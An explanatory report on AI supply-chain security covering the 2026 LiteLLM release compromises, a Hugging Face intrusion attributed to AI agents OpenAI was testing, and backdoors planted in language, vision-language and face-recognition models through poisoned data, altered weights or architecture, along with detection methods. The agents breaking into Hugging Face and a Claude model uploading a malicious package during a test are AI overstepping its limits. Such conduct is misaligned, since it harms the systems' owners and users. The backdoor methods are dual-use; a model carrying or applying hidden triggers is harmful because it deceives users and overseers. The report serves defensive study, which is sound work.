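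Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys as needing cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

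On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token, a string of characters that works in place of a login. The tool needed GitHub access to propose code changes. A restricted account would have been enough for that, but LiteLLM had given the tool a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. GitHub also treated the token as having passed the second step of a two-step login, so it didn't require another check before sensitive actions.

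The attacker now had owner access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. They ran automated jobs there to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. With these, they could propose a change as one employee and approve it as another, which attracts less attention than an owner overriding the rules.

The attacker first tried this approach on the repository that controls releases, but could not get the necessary approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. The altered system took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. The false Privacy Filter had also used a lookalike name, but in this case the people who might have noticed it were LiteLLM's own staff.

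The office laptop rule should have been another obstacle, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week to release bug fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them, so the attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that an owner could have removed the laptop rule anyway, so relaxing it mainly helped the attacker avoid conspicuous log entries.

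Their analysis corrects LiteLLM, which in its first updates suspected a recently patched flaw and said the tokens had come from the company's logs. Some news reports still carry that earlier account.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credential problem at the start | Aqua Security replaced exposed credentials over several days | LiteLLM failed to cancel an exposed master key |
| Route to publication | Poisoned Trivy read LiteLLM's publishing credentials | Owner's GitHub token let the attacker alter the release system |
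| How the malware was published | Direct upload, bypassing the release system | LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published it |
| Where users could get it | PyPI | PyPI and Docker registries |
| Time available | 2 h 32 min by PyPI's count, about 40 min by LiteLLM's | 1 h 44 min on PyPI, 2 h 34 min as Docker images |
| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The October download figure comes from the security company Wiz, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

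Before the two attacks, Aqua and LiteLLM had each noticed a credential exposure and started to deal with it, but the attacker used the part they had not yet fixed. This can happen because a company may have hundreds of keys and cancelling one can stop any program that depends on it, while an intruder needs only one key that still works.

The two attacks reached users by quite different routes, though, and different advice would have protected them. In March, people who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it used fixed versions of its components. In October, the image itself was malicious, and even the "main-stable" label pointed to it. Customers who used the private registry for paying businesses were not affected.

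A user in March could also, in principle, have noticed that the new versions had not come through LiteLLM's usual release process. That check would not have worked in October, because LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system built and signed the malicious release. The public source code for that version contained no malware, so comparing it with the finished package would have exposed the difference, but few users do this.

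The October malware ran whenever Python started, even for applications that never used LiteLLM. It looked for cloud passwords and the login files of AI coding assistants, and it tried to read the database where LiteLLM stores its users' credentials for AI providers. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. Wiz linked this to a known type of fraud in which criminals run AI services at the victim's expense.

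### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face traced the entry to a malicious dataset that exploited the system for processing uploaded data and ran code on it. The intruder then gained control of a machine, collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers. OpenAI described a different route, involving stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

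Hugging Face's account implies that the hub had the same problem as its users, because it accepts files from strangers and has to process them with software that may contain flaws. It processes far more files than any one user does, on machines connected to the rest of its systems.

The consequences for everyone else depend on what the intruder could read and change. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials. When it disclosed this, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, public datasets or the software it distributes.

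The Record does not report whether any of the stolen credentials would have allowed the agents to alter published files. Someone who can only read internal data might expose private projects, but someone who can write to the public repositories could replace a popular model's weights without changing the publisher's name, the description or the download count. This could happen through no fault of the publisher, and its account might show no unusual login.

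Hugging Face's finding is reassuring, but it reflects what investigators had found within days of a complicated intrusion, with more than 17,000 recorded events to work through. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the events with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the material contained attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines. Nothing public suggests that a user received an altered model. To check this, a user would need a record of what the file contained before July, and most users don't keep one.

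### Whether reliance on a few hubs makes users safer

When publishers distribute models and packages through a few large hubs instead of their own websites, one decision by a hub can protect everyone who hasn't yet installed a bad component. After PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in March, nobody had to track down copies on dozens of independent sites. A hub also gives people an obvious place to report problems. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM through a button it had added in 2024.

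A malicious release is harder to remove when a component is distributed through several outlets. In the October attack, LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC, and it was off PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company first had to wake the people with access to that registry.

Central checking has limits, however. People create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and PyPI relies heavily on outside researchers to scan them. Shortly after the March attack, the same kind of malware appeared in another popular package, telnyx. PyPI's automatic quarantine worked that time, but it acts only when enough trusted people have reported a package. The malicious telnyx release had been available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than the LiteLLM release, which administrators had dealt with by hand.

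The same hubs also spread bad releases quickly. If downloads in March arrived at an even rate, about 60,000 took place before anyone complained to PyPI. A malicious package can do damage even with few downloads. Anthropic has disclosed that a Claude model uploaded one to PyPI during a security test in 2026. The package infected 15 systems in less than an hour, according to G DATA (2026).

Removing a package doesn't recover the passwords it has stolen. G DATA warns that thieves may wait before they use them. Some of the passwords may belong to other publishers, and PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use credentials from one compromised package to poison the next. A large registry helps this cycle continue because many of the people who install its packages also publish their own.

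Concentrating components on a few large hubs probably makes users safer from impostors and hijacked releases, which are frequent and which a hub can withdraw within hours. It also makes users more vulnerable to an intrusion into a hub itself, which is rarer but could affect far more components at once. Smaller sites would limit the damage from any one intrusion, but many of them would have fewer security staff and fewer users to notice problems.

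Users can keep much of the benefit of a central registry by waiting before they install new versions. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in, for example, the past three days. Both LiteLLM attacks would have been over long before a user with this setting could install the malicious versions. The delay also holds back security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that lets urgent fixes through.

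A cooldown also depends on other people installing new versions without waiting. McMahon discovered the March malware because it ran on his computer. If every user had waited three days, the discovery would have been left to the researchers who deliberately examine new releases, though a delay does give them more time. But the setting is based on a version's publication date, so it would do little against an intruder inside a hub who altered a file that had been there for years.

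## Hidden behaviour inherited through data and weights

A model can contain a backdoor even when it comes from the right publisher and its files do nothing harmful when loaded. The backdoor is in what the model has learned or in the calculations it performs. Anyone who builds on the model may inherit the backdoor.

### What counts as a backdoor

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines a backdoor as a rule that sorts every possible input into triggers and non-triggers, together with the output the attacker wants on triggers. A backdoored model produces that output on triggers and behaves like an honestly trained model on everything else. Two error rates must both be low: the share of triggers that fail to activate the behaviour, and the share of other inputs that activate it by accident. A model that answers every message with "I hate you" never misses a trigger,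 but it is broken rather than backdoored because it gives the same answer to every other input.

A backdoor's trigger may be a fixed word or a coloured patch in a picture, but it can also be much less obvious. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Some of the programme's test models reacted to a patch only in one position or colour, and others to a sepia tint over the whole image. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short phrases scattered through a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model.

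A model that often confuses two road signs has an ordinary error, because nobody chose the inputs that cause it. In practice, ordinary errors can be hard to tell from planted backdoors. TrojAI's detectors raised many false alarms over models that were just badly trained. Models can also learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans".

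Backdoors also differ from inputs crafted to cause errors in a model that hasn't been tampered with, like the printed glasses described earlier, and from malicious code in a model file, which attacks the computer that loads the file.

### How training installs a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. To install a backdoor, an attacker adds a second loss for triggered examples:

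$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tau(x'_j)),\,t\big)$$

θ stands for the weights, f is the model and ℓ is the loss on one example. The first part averages the loss over n clean examples, each with an input x and its correct output y. The second part takes m other inputs, adds the trigger to each (τ) and measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's chosen output t. λ sets how much the second part counts. A model with a low loss on both parts is accurate on ordinary inputs and outputs t when the trigger is present.

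An attacker who runs the training can choose λ freely. If the attacker can only slip examples into somebody else's dataset, λ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, because ordinary training gives every example the same weight. This suggests that a larger dataset should dilute the poison until it no longer works.

### Poisoned data and the 250-document experiment

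Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found no such dilution in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more text and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into it. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

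The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. It counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by 50 after the trigger. In the poisoned models, it rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

When researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so training on more of it does not teach the model to stop responding to the trigger.

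The 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish, which is very easy to learn because it requires no understanding of the request and almost any nonsense will do. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. An attacker might instead want a model to write working code with a subtle security hole, but only for one company. The model would then have to learn a more complicated condition and a harder skill, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether that would take more than 250 documents. They also didn't put their pretrained models through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and that training might weaken the backdoor.

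Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the contents. In a 2023 conference talk that Reese and colleagues describe, Will Pearce explained that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and replace what they host, so developers who downloaded the dataset afterwards would get the attacker's version.

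### Altered weights and architectures

An attacker can download a good model, fine-tune it on triggered examples with any λ they like, and publish the result, without needing to hide documents in a public dataset. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers offered a tampered language model under a name that resembled a genuine publisher's.

An attacker can also leave the training data and the learned weights alone and change the architecture, the plan of calculations that uses the weights. In July 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, did this to models that process both images and text. They added one step to the calculation:

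$$\tilde{h}=h+s\,T(x)$$

In this formula, h is the list of numbers the model has computed partway through its work. T(x) is a check that gives 1 if the input x contains the trigger word and practically 0 if it doesn't. The steering vector s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. The researchers found s by running the model on prompts with and without the desired behaviour and subtracting one average internal state from the other. For one of their goals, making the model refuse harmless questions, 32 pairs of prompts were enough.

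With the trigger present, the model Qwen3-VL refused harmless questions about pictures 100% of the time on two datasets, and LLaVA refused 98.7% and 99.8% of the time. In a separate attack, both models judged every harmful image in two further datasets to be harmless. Accuracy without the trigger did not change. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the check intact because it contains no weights for training to adjust.

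The altered code is hard to spot. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the relevant file for each of two models. Most preferred the backdoored version, by 8 to 6 for one model and 10 to 4 for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found it, in one of the two models. The study was small and allowed little time for review, but the participants had the advantage of knowing which files to read.

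To load a model with an architectural backdoor, a user has to install the attacker's package or turn on trust_remote_code, and an attacker who can run code this way could steal passwords instead. But the backdoor needs no network connection and touches no other files, so running the model in an isolated process, which protects against password theft, would not stop it.

### What happens when others adapt the model

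Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but some backdoors survive it and even safety training, according to research that NIST cites. Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. As they continued training the poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly became less reliable. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, in ways they couldn't explain. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) hid backdoors in the parts of robot control models that fine-tuning changes least.

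More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one method, which disturbs the model's internal state during training, improved removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Their methods reduced the threat but also lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat, and defenders could not be sure the threat was gone.

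Compression makes a model smaller, usually by rounding its weights or deleting those that contribute little. Neither operation separates wanted from unwanted behaviour, so a backdoor may survive or disappear by accident. An attacker could also choose weights so that the hidden behaviour appears only after rounding. Users therefore need to test the compressed copy they will run.

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. If the teacher's outputs include triggered examples, the student can learn the backdoor directly. The student may also pick up traits from outputs unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. In one demonstration, a teacher instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

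In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a student model can partly inherit a backdoor from a teacher model through seemingly unrelated data. They trained the teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained the student on number sequences the teacher had generated, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names.

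Hidden behaviour usually passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same base model. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for instance. One proposed explanation is that models with the same starting weights share accidental links between unrelated words and numbers, so training on the teacher's numbers also shifts the student's other preferences toward the teacher's. A model with different starting weights would have different links.

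Even with a shared base, the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched and 12.9% when they didn't, compared with 8.9% before training. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, and they gave their student the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens (pieces of text), which a published text dataset would not normally include.

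A different method works across model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer that seemed to favour the target and trained other models on the rest. When the target was Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him or something closely related as its favourite in up to 96% of answers, Llama-3.1-8B in up to 74% and Gemma-4-12B in up to 6%. Models trained on clean answers never did so. The researchers could also make the preference appear only after a password.

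None of the 11 defences tested on the data reliably stopped the attack, even when another model rewrote every answer. The answers were ordinary sentences rather than numbers, so they may have carried faint hints in tone or choice of examples that the filters missed. That would explain why the models didn't need a common base. But nearly all the experiments used entirely poisoned datasets, and the attack grew weaker as the share of clean examples rose. Dilution probably helps here because every clean example works against a general preference, which isn't true of a response to a rare trigger.

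### Why good test scores are not enough

Buyers usually judge a model by its scores on standard tests. The argument that such scores cannot rule out a backdoor has four premises:

1. A score depends only on the model's outputs for the inputs in the test.
2. On inputs without the trigger, a well-made backdoored model performs as well as an honest one.
3. The tester doesn't know the trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all.
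4. The test is therefore very unlikely to contain the trigger.

A clean model and a backdoored one will therefore get about the same score. The first premise is true by definition, and the experiments above support the second. Whether the third holds depends on the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a quadrillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

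Backdoors in language models often also respond to incomplete or misspelled triggers, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. A tester could try 100,000 single tokens in an afternoon, but would still have to recognise the bad output.

Cryptography provides a much stronger version of the third premise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how to use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. Only the holder of a secret key can produce inputs that activate it. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has no practical way to find such an input. The paper also constructs backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights. But *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors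 in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that those apply only to specific training algorithms, not to deep learning models in general.

Kaneko proves that attackers who can only poison data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If the model learned the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too, so these attackers cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The proof is of limited practical help because a tester with a suspicious model normally has no examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights or architecture, as anyone who uploads a model can.

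The argument therefore holds for test scores, but a user who has the model's files can also examine its weights and internal activity, as most detection methods do.

### What detectors can find

Weight analysis compares the statistics of a model's weights with those of similar models, without running it. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model produce one particular output. TrojAI tested both on 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Trigger inversion arguably worked better, especially on larger models, but it needs much more computing power.

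Microsoft's scanner, a newer tool for language models, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts the model with the markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of those examples. The scanner then tests whether the recurring phrases draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable, as real triggers tend to do.

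Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect an active backdoor from this activity. Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that instead learns normal activity from clean inputs and flags anything unusual.

| Method | What the defender needs | Reported performance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Weights, and preferably similar clean models | Best on small models | Signal fades in large models |
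| Trigger inversion | Weights and much computing power | Arguably the most successful in TrojAI | Struggles with abstract triggers |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights of a language model | False alarms "low", with no figure in the announcement | Works best on triggers with one fixed response |
| TrojAI's probes | Examples with the trigger | Average score 0.935, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing | The trigger is usually unknown |
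| Briglia and colleagues' monitor | Clean examples and access to the running model | Caught 92.4% of attacks with 9.9% false alarms on one model, and 100% with 2.6% on another | Attackers could spread the change over several layers |

The false alarm rates matter because triggers are rare. A service that handled 10,000 harmless requests a day would get about 990 false alarms at a rate of 9.9%, and still get 260 at 2.6%.

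The scanner's results depend heavily on the kind of backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the memorisation step, not the whole scanner, on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger based on a topic or tone leaves fewer traces than a fixed phrase.

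Probes may not always need to be trained on the trigger to detect a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models, in some cases after training only on general examples without the trigger. But these probes detect a backdoor only when someone uses it, so they can't establish that a model is safe before a company installs it. Finding internal features that detect the trigger also doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some didn't control the response.

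All these figures come from backdoors that researchers made themselves, mostly without trying to evade the detector being tested. An attacker who can download a detector can keep adjusting a model until it passes. A negative result therefore mainly rules out the kinds of backdoor the detector was designed to find, though a positive result is still a good reason to investigate a model.

### Evidence from real incidents

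There is very little public evidence of learned backdoors in real attacks. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not then appearing outside research. TrojAI's detectors had been run on models from public repositories and had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The closest incidents Reese and colleagues describe did not involve learned backdoors, such as malicious code in model files and an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the company's model training. The attackers behind the false Privacy Filter and the LiteLLM releases later in 2026 also used ordinary malicious code. The people who altered conversation templates in November did change models' output, but they used readable instructions rather than changing the weights.

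This is only weak evidence that such backdoors don't exist, because the available detectors work poorly on large models and few users run them. But attackers have good reasons to prefer simpler methods. A password-stealing program is useful to them as soon as it runs, while a backdoor is useful only if a victim uses the model and the attacker can then get the trigger in front of it. That second step is difficult with a company's internal chatbot, but much easier with a camera that films everyone who walks up to a door.

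## Face recognition: one bad model in a chain

A face recognition system usually runs several models one after another, so a trigger has to get past all of them. A later model may reject the altered face, or it may make an error because an earlier model gave it unusual input. A backdoor that works perfectly in one model on its own might therefore fail in the full system.

### From camera image to match

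The first model, the detector, finds the faces in an image. It outputs a box around each face and the positions of a few landmarks, such as the eyes. An alignment program then crops, rotates and scales the picture so that the eyes are always in the same two places and the later models don't have to handle tilted heads.

Next, a liveness model estimates whether the camera is facing a live person or a printed photograph or screen. The system rejects anyone who fails this check. The embedding model then reduces the aligned face to an embedding, often of 512 numbers. It has been trained to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same person and different ones to pictures of different people. This also works for people who weren't in the training data, so an office can enrol a new employee by storing one more embedding, without retraining.

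Finally, a short program compares the new embedding, e₁, with a stored one, e₂, and reports a match if

$$\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}\;\ge\;\delta$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The operator chooses the threshold δ. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users.

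Alignment and comparison are ordinary code. Vendors are more likely to buy or download the three models. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) notes that very accurate embedding models are free online and that designers often retrain only the last layers. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best datasets and methods for liveness checks are private. A vendor without its own will probably buy a liveness model. So the three models in a product can come from three suppliers.

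### Twenty pipelines, one backdoored model at a time

Le Roux and colleagues studied how a single backdoored model affects a complete system, in a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). They built pipelines from all 20 combinations of two detectors, two liveness models and five embedding models. They then tried 15 attack scenarios, which differed in the model attacked, the behaviour it learned and the trigger. In most of them, the attacker could only poison the training data.

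The triggers included a small square patch, a pair of glasses, a patterned mask and a faint wave pattern spread over the whole face. In the main experiments, the researchers added them digitally to existing photographs.

The main attack needs an insider who is allowed to enrol. The insider wears the trigger while the system records their face. Afterwards, anyone who wears the same trigger can pass as the insider. Unlike holding the door open for a friend, this attack lets any number of people in later, when the insider may be somewhere else.

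In tests of individual models, the best attacks on detectors succeeded 99.6% of the time, and the best attacks on liveness checks and embedding models succeeded 100% of the time. The backdoored models that trained successfully were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary faces. Earlier researchers had to control the training process to plant this kind of backdoor in a modern embedding model, but these attacks needed only poisoned data.

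In one embedding model, a patch backdoor still worked almost perfectly when only 0.05% of the training pictures were poisoned, but failed at 0.01%. The model trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so at the lower rate only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned picture. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the model forgot the trigger between those batches. Souly and colleagues found that for language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. This experiment can't show whether the same is true here, because the researchers didn't vary the size of the dataset.

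### Measuring an attack from end to end

To measure an attack on the whole system, Le Roux and colleagues multiply three numbers and call the result the survival rate:

$$\text{survival rate}=D\times L\times M$$

D is the detector's average precision on faces with the trigger, a score that reflects both missed faces and false detections. L is the share of detected faces that pass the liveness check. M is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches, counting only faces that passed the liveness check.

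The highest result in the paper's main table comes from a backdoored detector that misplaces facial landmarks. When the wave pattern is present, the detector reports the landmarks as if someone had rotated the face by 30 degrees. The alignment program trusts these positions and produces a crooked picture. In a pipeline with a liveness model called AENet and an embedding model called MobileFaceNet, D was 97.4%, L was 97.6% and M was 98.3%:

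$$0.974\times0.976\times0.983\approx0.934$$

The attack therefore had a survival rate of 93.4%, although both later models were clean. The faces in this test belonged to live people, whom the liveness check was supposed to accept, so the 97.6% does not mean that the check mistook photographs for people. The researchers used pictures of fake faces, such as printed photographs, only when the liveness model was the backdoored one.

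The formula counts detection and liveness only once, although both the insider and the attacker have to pass them. This is reasonable if the insider can keep trying to enrol until they succeed. If each had just one attempt, some of the lower survival rates would fall a lot. For example, the survival rate of a patch backdoor in this pipeline's embedding model would drop from 19.8% to about 4%.

The next table shows the strongest wave-pattern attack of each type. The second column covers the pipeline just described, and the last two give the range across the ten pipelines with each liveness model.

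| Backdoored model and behaviour | Main pipeline | Pipelines with AENet | Pipelines with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misplaces landmarks | 93.4% | 81.7–93.9% | 0.7–1.6% |
| Detector reports a face where there is only a pattern | 71.8% | 68.3–72.3% | 72.9–84.1% |
| Liveness check accepts fake faces | 82.5% | 19.3–91.5% | 18.5–84.9% |
| Embedding model matches different people | 71.3% | 35.9–78.3% | 34.8–68.6% |

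### Why an early model can be the better target

The embedding model determines who someone is, but a backdoor there works only on faces that reach the model. In the main pipeline, the embedding model with the patch backdoor matched 97.8% of the pairs it received, but the survival rate was so low because the liveness check let through only 20.5% of the live people wearing the patch. The wave pattern did better because 79.4% of the faces carrying it passed the check.

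A backdoored detector passes crooked faces to both later models, which were trained only on properly aligned ones. The embedding model can then give different people similar embeddings. The effect is clearest with the embedding model IRSE50. When the wave pattern covered properly aligned faces, a clean copy of IRSE50 matched 21.0% of pairs of different people. With crooked faces, it matched 97.1%. The comparison is a little rough because the aligned faces were fakes and the crooked ones were live, but the difference is very large.

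Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The detector in the 93.4% example had an average precision of 97.9% on a standard test, compared with 97.8% for the clean version.

However, the landmark attack depends heavily on which liveness model comes next. It nearly always failed in the ten pipelines with MobileNetV2, which rejected almost all the crooked faces. The paper's main text does not discuss this contrast, but the detailed results in its appendix show it. A vendor could block this attack by choosing a different liveness model, perhaps without knowing the attack exists.

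The other detector attack was more reliable, with survival rates of at least 68.3% in all 20 pipelines. It makes the detector report a face wherever a certain pattern appears. The insider enrols with the pattern and the attacker later shows it again, so the system compares two pictures of the same pattern and the attacker's own face hardly matters. This is probably a better reason than the 93.4% figure to protect detectors as carefully as embedding models.

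### How far the results go

Some of the success comes from the triggers themselves. In the main pipeline with a backdoored liveness check, the clean embedding model still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when the wave pattern covered both faces. With IRSE50, the figure was only 21.0%, and this difference explains most of the wide range for liveness attacks in the table. The study doesn't report results for the wave pattern when all three models are clean, so it is hard to tell how much each backdoor adds.

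One trigger did get through pipelines in which every model was clean. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes FIBA, an attack that requires no access to the training data. The insider enrols wearing a pattern designed to make different people's embeddings alike. When Le Roux and colleagues tested a FIBA mask, its survival rate was 21.9% to 26.3%, slightly higher than that of the patch backdoors in embedding models. The mask is larger and more conspicuous than a patch, but an attacker with an insider may still gain little by tampering with an embedding model unless they can use something like the wave pattern.

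An attack that needed no insider would be much more serious. The researchers tried to train embedding models so that a person wearing the trigger would match many people who had enrolled normally. On isolated models, the attack succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, and the highest success rates came from models that had trained poorly.

Other triggers failed at different points in the pipeline. One pattern, optimised to activate a particular part of the liveness model, fooled that model 100% of the time when it was tested alone but had a survival rate of 0.2% in the main pipeline. Alignment probably damaged the pattern. A small patch got 43.3% of fake faces past the backdoored liveness check, but the clean embedding model then matched only 2.9% of the pairs, so the survival rate was 1.2%.

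The survival rate also leaves out the most obvious use of a backdoored liveness check. An attacker could print a photograph of a real employee, add the trigger and hold it up to the camera. The embedding model might then correctly recognise the employee, without anyone having enrolled with a trigger. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) studies attacks on liveness checks, using a technique for disguising identities in photographs to create the poisoned training data. It concludes from tests on public datasets that the threat is practical.

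Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge that their liveness models were simpler than the best commercial ones. They also didn't test two backdoored models working together, or attacks meant to stop the system from recognising someone. A preliminary test with an extra model that rejects poor-quality pictures gave survival rates of 29.8% to 51.3%, so the extra check wasn't enough to stop the attacks. But the patch did better with the check than without it. An added filter can't explain that, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

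### Tests in front of a real camera

Le Roux and colleagues also tried some attacks with printed patterns and an ordinary webcam. The pattern that the detector identifies as a face had a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the attacker used the same printout. The landmark attack was less reliable. The detector flickered between the correct and false positions, and the researchers did not calculate a survival rate for it.

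For another test, they backdoored an embedding model to respond to a beige sticky note held against the face. They photographed the note 20 times at different angles and added these pictures to the training data. The attack always worked on digital images. They then took pictures of ten people over two days. The survival rate was about 70% for pairs of pictures taken on the same day and about 20% for pairs taken on different days, probably because the lighting and other conditions had changed.

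The lower figure is more relevant for most doors, because the insider would usually enrol days or weeks before the attacker arrived. One success in five could still be enough if the system allows repeated attempts and nobody is watching. The attack also failed if the person's hand covered two or more sides of the note, or if someone had drawn a large circle on it.

These tests don't show that anyone could use the wave pattern at a real door. An attacker would have to cover their whole face with faint, even stripes. Earlier research has used projected light as a trigger, so an attacker might be able to project the stripes.

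### Removing the identity that a model learns too quickly

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that an embedding model trained from scratch learns to match faces with the trigger faster than it learns to recognise ordinary people. A fixed pattern is much easier to learn than a face. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, uses this difference. After every 500 batches, the training program deletes all pictures of the person the model currently recognises best, stopping once it has removed ten people.

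In tests on five model designs, the method removed the poisoned identity early, and the model then unlearned the backdoor. The attack success rate was zero after 3,000 batches. The method also deleted nine innocent people's pictures, but with thousands of people in the dataset, the finished models were about as accurate as normally trained ones.

Only the people who train the model can use this defence, so it doesn't help a company that downloads a finished model. It also relies on the poisoned pictures being concentrated in a few identities. Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on pictures of many people and limiting the number of pictures per person, which would make it harder to put enough poisoned pictures under one name.

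### Editing the weights to hide or merge people

Zehavi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can make an embedding model fail on chosen people without a trigger, an insider or any training. The attacker downloads a public model, changes the weights of its last layer with one calculation, and publishes the result as an improved version.

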